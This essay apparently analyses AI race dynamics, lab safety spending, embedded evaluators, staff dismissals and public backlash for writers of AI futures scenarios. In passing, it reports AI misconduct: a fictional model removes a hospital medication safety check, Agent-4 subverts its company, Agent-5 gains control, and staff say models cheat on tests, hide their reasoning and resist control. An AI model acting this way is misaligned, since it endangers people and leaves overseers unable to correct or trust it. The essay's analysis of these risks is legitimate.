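In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain's rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are only one month behind. In the spring of 2027 the companies' boards argue about whether to release their newest systems. Some executives want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others reply that the first company to reach the market will attract the revenue and investment it needs to build more datacentres. The executives who want to sell win, so the public gets much stronger systems than it does in *AI 2027*.

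One of these systems, Neuro-2, removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent. At this point, Elaris devotes 7 percent to safety and OpenBrain 3 percent.

If a leading company raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent, the share left for everything else falls from 96 to 91 percent, a cut of about 5 percent. Assuming that research slows in proportion and rivals continue at the same pace, the company would lose 19 days of progress over a year.

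| Decision by the leader | Time lost in a year | If it was one month ahead | If it was six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise safety share from 4 to 9 percent | 19 days | 11 days ahead | More than 5 months ahead |
| Raise safety share from 3 to 20 percent | 64 days | 1 month behind | About 4 months ahead |
| Pause for three months | 91 days | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead |

A company six months ahead could take any of these measures without losing its lead, but a company one month ahead could take only those that delay it least. The calculation probably overstates how much safety work slows a company down, because some of that work also helps it compete. In the later scenario, Elaris at first avoids a faster method in which AI systems reason in numbers that humans can't read, because it values its reputation for reliability. It adopts the method safely after drawing on NeuroMorph's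 research into how models work inside.

A pause also achieves less when the lead is narrow. If the nearest rival carries on, it will have an equally dangerous system a month later, so the leader gives up its lead for very little extra time. A joint pause would avoid this, but every close competitor would have to take part. In the scenario, NeuroMorph and Elaris decide to merge instead, partly to beat OpenBrain to superintelligence.

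A company's closest rival may be abroad. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a comfortable lead over other American companies, but its leaders cite DeepCent, a Chinese company two months behind, when they hesitate to pause. Scenario writers should therefore measure a company's lead over the closest competitor that would continue if the company paused.

Close competition can make it easier for a government to stop one company, even though it makes each company less willing to stop by itself. In the later scenario, the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and the country can still use Elaris's system. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, shutting down Agent-4 means returning to much weaker models.

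The many-company story ends better for reasons other than the size of the lead, so it isn't evidence that a crowded race is safer. Its lead author gave little weight to how a race discourages safety spending, because OpenBrain already spent only 3 percent on safety in *AI 2027*. The author is also more optimistic about aligning AI than the rest of the team, which helps explain why Elaris succeeds.

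### Unreleased models in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies did some of what each scenario describes, competing to sell strong models while using stronger ones themselves. In April Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August it disclosed a stronger system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and producing training data. It had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Two more unreleased models followed by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

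Anthropic's handling of Model 2 is close to what OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, except that Anthropic told the public about Model 2 in a risk report. In the scenario, the public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak. A scenario writer can therefore have the public know that a stronger model exists without knowing most of the details.

Internal models also make it hard to tell which company is ahead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With the internal models included, there is a sustained acceleration. Public rankings may be just as misleading about a company's lead. A company that can't see its rivals' best systems may assume that they are close behind and refuse to pause, even when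 its lead would allow it to.

### How much faster Anthropic's research became

From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On a combined index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training computing power was not the cause, and thought that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

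Humans still directed the research. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but if these estimates were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity only doubled the company's progress. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, an enormous workforce of superhuman coders makes progress on algorithms only four times faster.

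According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The scenario's assumption that a company would use its strongest models to build the next ones has held up well. Its assumption that outsiders would see almost none of this work has held up less well, because METR saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic hadn't released, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's outside evaluators get a weaker model for a week.

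### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators can have access to a company's data without the public seeing the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on whether anything was about to slow the research down, which matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion.

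According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the danger. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons for the redactions are plausible, but a company can use the safety argument to withhold almost any useful finding about AI research.

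Anthropic's August risk report shows why independent access still matters. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was technically accurate, but readers couldn't tell how close the company was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

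Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators work inside them for longer. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

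Embedded evaluators could replace the whistleblower in a scenario, since they can report a danger without breaking a promise to the company. Delaying their report by a few weeks hardly matters at today's pace, but it would matter a great deal in *AI 2027*, where by September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. A writer who includes evaluators should decide how quickly they can publish and whether they can warn the government before the company finishes its redactions.

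### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the data mean. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, which says the company's only stated reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Korbak answered that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni thought the company was implying a leak of its intellectual property, and denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three warned that their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking openly or working with outside organisations.

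OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. That policy may be reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging which account is right.

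Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreements suggest that it didn't. They don't show why OpenAI dismissed the three, and remaining employees might still decide that it is safer to tell evaluators less. In *AI 2027*, the government's security clearances push out people who sympathise with AI safety. Ordinary confidentiality rules may have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whatever the managers intended.

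### Staff who think the models are unsafe to release

On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees worried that training with rewards teaches advanced models to cheat on tests, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. In some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

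These companies' public models gave a poor idea of what worried their staff. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Many scenarios treat keeping a model in-house as the cautious choice, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, and in *AI 2027* Agent-4 does its damage before any customer has used it. Restricting a model to internal use protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model with its own goals, and may increase that danger by giving the model access to the company's research and security.

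People who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so two dozen sources can't show how common these views are. A petition asking the American government to slow AI development is better evidence. Wang was one of the 1,386 people who signed it, and guessed that they made up about 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading laboratories, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That is a lot of people asking for limits on their own work. The rest may disagree, or they may share the worry but fear for their jobs.

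### Leaders who ask for regulation

In *AI 2027*, companies ask for regulation once they are losing, but in 2026 the leading companies asked for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes how Amodei called for binding rules in his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" while Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing bigger models and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) explains that executives and researchers increasingly thought no company could safely slow the race by itself.

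The calculation about narrow leads helps explain this, because a rule that binds everyone lets a leading company slow down without losing its lead. The rule might even keep competitors from catching up. A leader's support for industry-wide limits is therefore only weak evidence that it is concerned about safety, and its support for a rule that let rivals catch up would be stronger evidence.

The companies also slowed down a little without such a rule. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. That same month Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two in public, said that it had no need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra,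 to meet its safety standards, as Inc. Russia reported. Anthropic had also put off the first stage of training for a recent model while it improved security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*

One reader of the many-company scenario suggested naming real companies and writing a different story for each possible leader, since each has its own record of behaviour. That would be more concrete, but a writer relying on the companies' reputations would probably have predicted that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic would delay a model and OpenAI would press ahead.

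### Profit, mission or a divided organisation

A writer can assume that a company seeks profit, that it believes in a mission, or that its members want different things. All three accounts fit much of what happened in 2026, so the most useful evidence is whatever is hard to explain under one of them.

| A company as | Explains well | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker | Releasing stronger models shortly before selling shares | Long training pauses that no customer, investor or regulator wanted |
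| Believer in a mission | Delays to training; calls for limits on everyone | Refusing a monitored slowdown that every close rival would join |
| Divided organisation | Leaks, resignations and petitions alongside faster research | The same decisions no matter who is in charge |

Profit and mission are hardest to tell apart as motives when companies are racing. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Executives who sincerely believe that their company is the safest have a moral as well as a financial reason to stay ahead. They might race harder than someone who cared only about money and saw that a disaster would ruin the business. Either motive could explain the behaviour described by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving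 superintelligence", according to a separate report in Fortune (2026).

The divided organisation fits the events of 2026 best. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in the same weeks that METR found the company's progress had doubled. *AI 2027* also describes OpenBrain this way, with a worried safety team, torn leaders and a chief executive who steers the committee towards a compromise. But a writer can't tell from the division alone who will win, so the story has to specify who can stop a training run, what that person knows, and what would be lost by stopping it.

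Employees' influence also depends on how much the company needs them. In *AI 2027*, staff protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive, although by June most of OpenBrain's human employees can no longer contribute usefully to the research, so a threat to resign would do little to slow the company. Human researchers were still essential at Anthropic in October 2026, so a scenario in which employees force a pause is more believable if they act before AI can do most of their work.

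The AI Futures Project uses corporate analogies mainly to describe AI systems. It compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants to make a profit and obeys regulations only as far as necessary, and compares Agent-4's attempt to subvert OpenBrain to a company's attempt to capture its regulator. It also likens OpenBrain's staff overseeing their AI systems to the board of directors overseeing the company, since both groups can barely follow the work they oversee. The board comparison is the most useful for modelling companies because a board, like the Oversight Committee, may depend on those it supervises for the evidence that would justify stopping them.

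Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that the biggest companies agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which they would need extra safety guarantees to continue. They have made no binding agreement. If they drew one up with monitoring that every company trusted, a leading company that still refused to sign could no longer blame its refusal on less responsible rivals.

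## Deciding how the public reacts

Most of the people superintelligence would affect don't work for a government or an AI company. They can vote, sue, strike, protest, refuse to have a datacentre nearby or do nothing. Scenario writers usually give them one of three roles. In the first, they are bystanders who may love or hate AI, but a small group of officials and executives makes every important decision. In the second, public opposition slows the building or use of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the third, angry voters push governments to extremes by demanding something officials would never have chosen themselves, such as a total ban.

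People can also change the course of a scenario without having any opinion about AI. *AI doomsday?* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which laid-off workers spend less, which causes more layoffs and eventually social upheaval. By 2028 office workers have moved into low-paid jobs and pushed down wages there, and the government has to support more households with less tax revenue. Protest comes only in May 2028, when an "Occupy Silicon Valley" movement blocks the entrances to Anthropic's and OpenAI's San Francisco offices for several weeks, according to bb.lv's *The End of the World by AI?* (2026). The blockade would embarrass the companies, but their models would keep running in datacentres elsewhere. The fall in spending does more harm to the companies' customers than the protest.

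### Why public opinion changes so little in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project gives the American public strong opinions in *AI 2027* but very little influence over OpenBrain.

| Date in the story | What the public does or thinks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Nothing |
| July 2027 | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, a net approval of −35 | In August, job training and unemployment insurance |
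| October 2027 | 20% name AI as the country's most important problem, after the leak about Agent-4 | Subpoenas and the Oversight Committee |
| November 2027, race ending | Most people support negotiating with China | The President refuses, because America is winning |
| 2028, race ending | People lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced | Agent-5 gains more control |

Secrecy is one reason the public has so little effect. People are angry about jobs in July, but they first hear of Agent-4 in October, the month the committee votes on it. Another is that the White House knows AI is unpopular but has decided that losing to China would be worse. It offers voters some help, points to a booming stock market and carries on.

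The public's influence also depends on when elections fall. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, four months after the midterm elections. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. No federal election falls between those dates, and the next presidential election is in November 2028. Federal elections come every 24 months, so a nine-month climb to superintelligence that began at a random time would include one only about 38 percent of the time. A climb five times slower would always include at least one, and voters could remove a president who ignored them.

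Later in the race ending, Agent-5 manages the economic transition so well, and politicians become so generous, that the unemployed are content. Most people have also heard warnings about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes that never came true, so they dismiss the remaining critics as Luddites. This is one of the more believable parts of the story, though it would be less so if the benefits took several years to reach people who had lost their jobs in the first few months.

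The same anger has a larger effect in the slowdown ending, where it helps persuade a majority of the ten committee members. A writer who wants the public to matter more could therefore keep public opinion the same and move the leak to June, giving Congress, the courts and the protesters four more months.

### An election and a dividend in AI 2040

In *AI 2040* the public plays the third role, at least at first. Its concern about AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and gives the new president a mandate to act.

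The election explains why the government acts, but it doesn't explain why voters end up with a careful international agreement. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol, a measure that many of the officials involved probably disliked. An angry electorate could just as easily support a ban on AI, a takeover of the companies or a race against China. Scott Alexander admits in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario simply makes America wise. To explain how voters keep making good choices in the 2030s, the scenario includes AI forecasters and advisers with such good records that politicians, journalists and ordinary people trust them. That is a strong assumption, because a few years earlier the same public had made its fear of AI the main issue of an election.

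Once AI systems can do most office work, the government pays every citizen a share of the proceeds. This "citizen's dividend" starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Paying the 2033 amount to about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the country produced in 2025. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow fourfold. The rest of the increase has to come from the price adjustment or from giving citizens a much larger share of the proceeds, and a larger share would itself be a political fight.

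Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview about the plan, report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Kokotajlo expects people to feel very rich but is much less sure about the social effects. He predicts that today's political factions will be destroyed and rebuilt around new disputes, some over ideas that AI systems came up with. The dividend removes poverty as a cause of unrest, and the story assumes that loss of status, purpose or influence won't cause unrest instead.

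*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay in the newsletter freesystems, argues that people who are losing out usually force a new social contract on the powerful. The powerful don't hand one down in advance to a public that hasn't yet decided what it wants. On that view, the dividend would need a movement to demand it, and *AI 2040* should show the strikes or the campaign that won it.

In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in case AI displaced workers on a large scale, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores lost the primary after a group funded by AI investors and OpenAI's president spent millions against the campaign, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* We can't infer from a crowded primary what voters thought of the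 dividend, but the spending shows that the industry can oppose a popular idea long before it reaches Congress.

### Sleepwalking into disaster

Critics often object that scenarios like *AI 2027* treat people as passive. Stefan Schubert, a Swedish philosopher, named this error "sleepwalk bias" in a 2016 essay. Forecasters show it when they underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Schubert's examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to head off a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. But governments gave workers pensions and the vote, and programmers repaired the computers. A forecast of disaster can even turn out wrong because it frightens people into preventing the disaster.

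The objection is a good reason to check any story in which danger grows for years and nobody responds, but it is weaker against a fast scenario. Programmers knew decades ahead when the Y2K computer failures would occur, they agreed on what was wrong, and nobody profited from leaving the fault in place. An intelligence explosion might give people only months to respond, while experts were still arguing about the evidence and companies were making large profits. People also sometimes fail to prevent disasters that many of them fear, as Europe's governments did in 1914. The public in *AI 2027* does protest, disapprove and demand action, so the disagreement is over whether that response is enough when ten people hold the decision.

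A more serious version of the argument concerns slow scenarios, where people have plenty of time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any AI system plotting against them. It starts from the idea that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. When AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, a company that replaces its staff gains an advantage over one that doesn't, and so does a state. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but it also removes a reason to listen to the people who were replaced.

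The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made culture can shape what voters want, so people find it harder to use politics to repair the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the end of this process as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil revenue needs little from its taxpayers and can often ignore them.

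In a paper from August 2026, Jedlička criticises this account and others like it for containing only feedback that makes matters worse, and for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that in real societies people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, and other people organise against them. The trend could slow, reverse or break suddenly, and a war or a political crisis might change its direction permanently.

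Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them useless might revolt years before it could. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people cause because they think superintelligence is approaching. The disruption could be severe even if the technology turned out to be disappointing.

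Jedlička is right that a slow decline with no serious conflict is implausible. But Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument is about how much power protesters would have, and a general strike threatens a government only if the country needs the strikers. Opposition would have to become effective before AI had replaced most workers and perhaps most soldiers. The outcome therefore depends on two dates that a scenario writer can set: the year in which large numbers of people decide to resist and the year in which the state could manage without them. Jedlička's objection is very strong if resistance comes ten years before the state could manage without these people, but if it comes two years after, a gradual decline is still plausible, though it would include riots.

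Resistance may also divide the public instead of uniting it. Jedlička lists attachment to AI among the forces that scenarios neglect, along with people's tendency to push back when they feel their freedom is threatened. In *AI 2027*, 10 percent of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" by July 2027. Some of them would probably join protests in support of AI.

### What the polls measure

Americans were already suspicious of AI in 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, cites a November 2025 poll for the communications firm Edelman in which few Americans were confident about AI or wanted to see more of it. In August 2026, survey researchers questioned 1,000 adults about datacentres and reported the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were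 not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covers an exit poll from that November, and Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe another, by NBC News.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, November 2025 | Americans | Being "confident" about AI | 32% |
| Edelman, November 2025 | Americans | Wanting greater use of AI in everyday life | 17% |
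| Survey researchers, August 2026 | 1,000 adults, nationally representative | Opposing datacentres in their own community | 65% |
| NBC News, November 2026 | Voters | Opposing a new datacentre in their own community | 76% |
| NBC News, November 2026 | Voters | Datacentres as a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| CBS News, November 2026 | Thousands of voters | Whether AI does more good or harm | Most said more harm |

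Survey wording greatly affects the results. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (May 2026) found that many people feared losing their jobs to AI but that a majority seemed optimistic about its overall effect. Answers varied with age and with how the survey framed the subject. A few months later, most voters in the CBS exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good. Opinion may have worsened over the summer, which included the attack on Hugging Face, but the two surveys also questioned different people in different ways, so a scenario writer can't reliably infer a trend from them.

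Results for subgroups are less certain than those for the whole sample. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 65 percent who oppose local datacentres are clearly a majority. The August survey also found opposition among 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. If about 300 respondents were Republicans, the margin for that group would be nearly 6 points, too wide to show that most Republicans were opposed. The much larger CBS poll resolves this doubt, because most Republicans in it also opposed a new datacentre in their area.

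People who dislike datacentres don't necessarily fear superintelligence. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent of those in the August survey mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A company that paid for its own power and used less water might therefore win over many opponents without changing its models.

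Disliking AI also doesn't necessarily mean voting on it. More than half of the voters in both exit polls called datacentres a crucial or major factor, but voters can give that answer about many issues at once. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still came first. A stricter test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations noted in mid-2026 that AI didn't appear among the top issues in Gallup's latest results. In *AI 2027*, 20 percent of Americans name AI in October 2027, which would put it among the country's leading concerns. McGuire nevertheless expects AI policy to be the most important issue of the 2028 election, as it is in *AI 2040*, because the technology is already unpopular and has only begun to affect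 daily life.

### What the 2026 midterms changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a newly prominent issue. It lists job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots as topics on which candidates of both parties campaigned, but not superintelligence. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did badly and those favouring safety did well.

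The August survey gives some support to the idea that AI helped the Democrats. Among people who opposed local datacentres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people may have adopted the view of datacentres held by a candidate they already preferred, and a survey taken at one moment can't rule that out.

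Whatever caused the result, it will take a long time to change the law. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains that Congress can investigate, provide or refuse money, and delay, but is unlikely to change AI policy without the president's signature. The Democrats are short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. They also disagree about what to pass. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), some want safety standards, while others would make AI companies apply for a charter as banks do. The article predicts that many proposals will remain stuck until the next presidential campaign.

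Voters can't replace the president until January 2029, but congressional oversight can start sooner. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Hearings and subpoenas might reveal an AI like Agent-4 earlier than a whistleblower would, but they wouldn't switch it off. In a scenario set in 2027, a hostile Congress could plausibly expose a great deal without being able to stop much of it.

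### Local fights over datacentres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest successes in local politics, where they don't need Congress or the president. In November 2025 Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years and wanted to spend $15 billion on new capacity, mostly for datacentres, according to AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025).

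A year later voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit datacentres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some were outright bans by a city or county, and others only required approval or dealt with zoning. The Cato Institute opposes most regulation, but its count is useful because the total alone could suggest a national revolt.

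Texas shows how quickly politicians can change their minds. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the centre of AI development, then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for datacentres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium. A writer who has a government give in to public pressure should also decide whether its officials carry out the order.

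Local bans can move construction without reducing it. The Cato Institute mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia and Elon Musk's renewed interest in putting datacentres in space. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of AI progress to growth in computing power. If widespread bans halved that growth, progress could slow by only about a quarter, or somewhat more if researchers also ran short of computers for experiments. The leading companies would probably cut sales to customers before they cut research.

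### Courts, strikes and protest

A lawsuit lets a small group act without winning an election. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite the companies' own leaders as evidence of the danger.

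This suit asks for much more than California's, filed four days later, which concerns one company's conduct in testing. Judges are usually reluctant to halt an entire industry over a harm that hasn't happened, so the case will probably fail or end in a narrower outcome. But a judge can order a company to stop an activity while a case continues, so suing is one of the few ways a member of the public could halt a training run within weeks. Even a losing case could force companies to hand over internal documents, which might affect public opinion the way the leaked memo does in *AI 2027*.

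Strikes have so far limited how employers use AI, but have had little effect on its development. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won an agreement that studios can't make them use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days in October 2024 and later won limits on port automation in a six-year contract. Both groups could halt a business because it couldn't replace them, a kind of power that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode. Protest can still work after the protesters have lost their jobs, but only if it frightens or persuades someone who has the power to act.

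### Four precedents for a backlash

Writers who expect a strong public reaction usually compare AI to an earlier technology or product that people turned against. The comparison is useful only if it covers what the opposition stopped and how much continued elsewhere.

| Case | What opposition stopped or helped to stop | Where | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, 1979 | New reactor projects, though not those well under way | United States | About three decades |
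| Genetically modified crops, from 1998 | New approvals at first, then most cultivation | Much of the European Union | Approvals for about six years, cultivation for more than 25 |
| The Luddites, 1811–16 | Some textile machines | Parts of northern England and the Midlands | Months or a few years |
| Prohibition, 1920–33 | Legal production and sale of alcohol | United States | Nearly 14 years |

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American orders for new reactors had already collapsed, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but regulators approved no new reactor project from then until 2012, so it is often cited as a warning shot that changed an industry. Dozens of reactors that were unfinished in 1979 still opened in the following years,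 and France kept building. Public opposition had the most effect where local governments could block a plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation plans for the Shoreham plant, which closed in 1989 without ever selling power commercially.

An AI company with enormous revenue would be harder to stop than utilities that were already cancelling reactor orders before the Three Mile Island accident. The nuclear case is a better guide to a scenario in which investment is already falling when an accident halts it. A backlash can also fade. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor agreed to restart it to supply power for Microsoft's datacentres.

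European opposition to genetically modified crops lasted longer, although scientists found no evidence that the approved crops were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and most have. But farmers in North and South America adopted the crops very widely, and Europe kept importing modified soya to feed its animals. If the public reacted to AI in the same way, Europeans might keep it out of schools and hospitals while American and Chinese companies kept working towards superintelligence. Regional bans work well for products that people worry about consuming, but this one would protect Europeans poorly from a danger that can cross borders.

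The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines that threatened their wages and trade. They won some concessions from frightened employers, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of troops, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Mechanisation continued. Hardly any of the Luddites could vote, so their defeat is weak evidence of what a democracy would do if most of its voters lost their jobs. It is more relevant to a country without free elections, or to the later stages of gradual disempowerment, when votes may have little influence.

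Prohibition is the best evidence that Americans can force a drastic national measure on a large, profitable industry. Campaigners needed decades to do it. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, told its supporters to vote for candidates who opposed alcohol and against those who didn't, regardless of party. Politicians feared these voters because they would switch parties over a single issue. The polls of 2026 show little sign of a comparable group for AI. Many states had already passed their own bans by the time the constitutional ban took effect in 1920, so the measures in Ohio might be a more important early sign than the national polls.

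Prohibition never stopped people drinking, because anyone could make alcohol in a cellar. Inspectors would find a ban on large training runs much easier to enforce, because nobody can train a frontier model that way. But the ban could still be repealed for financial reasons. Prohibition ended in 1933 partly because the government badly needed the taxes it had once collected on alcohol during the Depression. A government that had banned frontier AI would come under similar pressure in the first recession, especially if other countries were still selling it.

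## Testing the choices in role-play exercises and simulations

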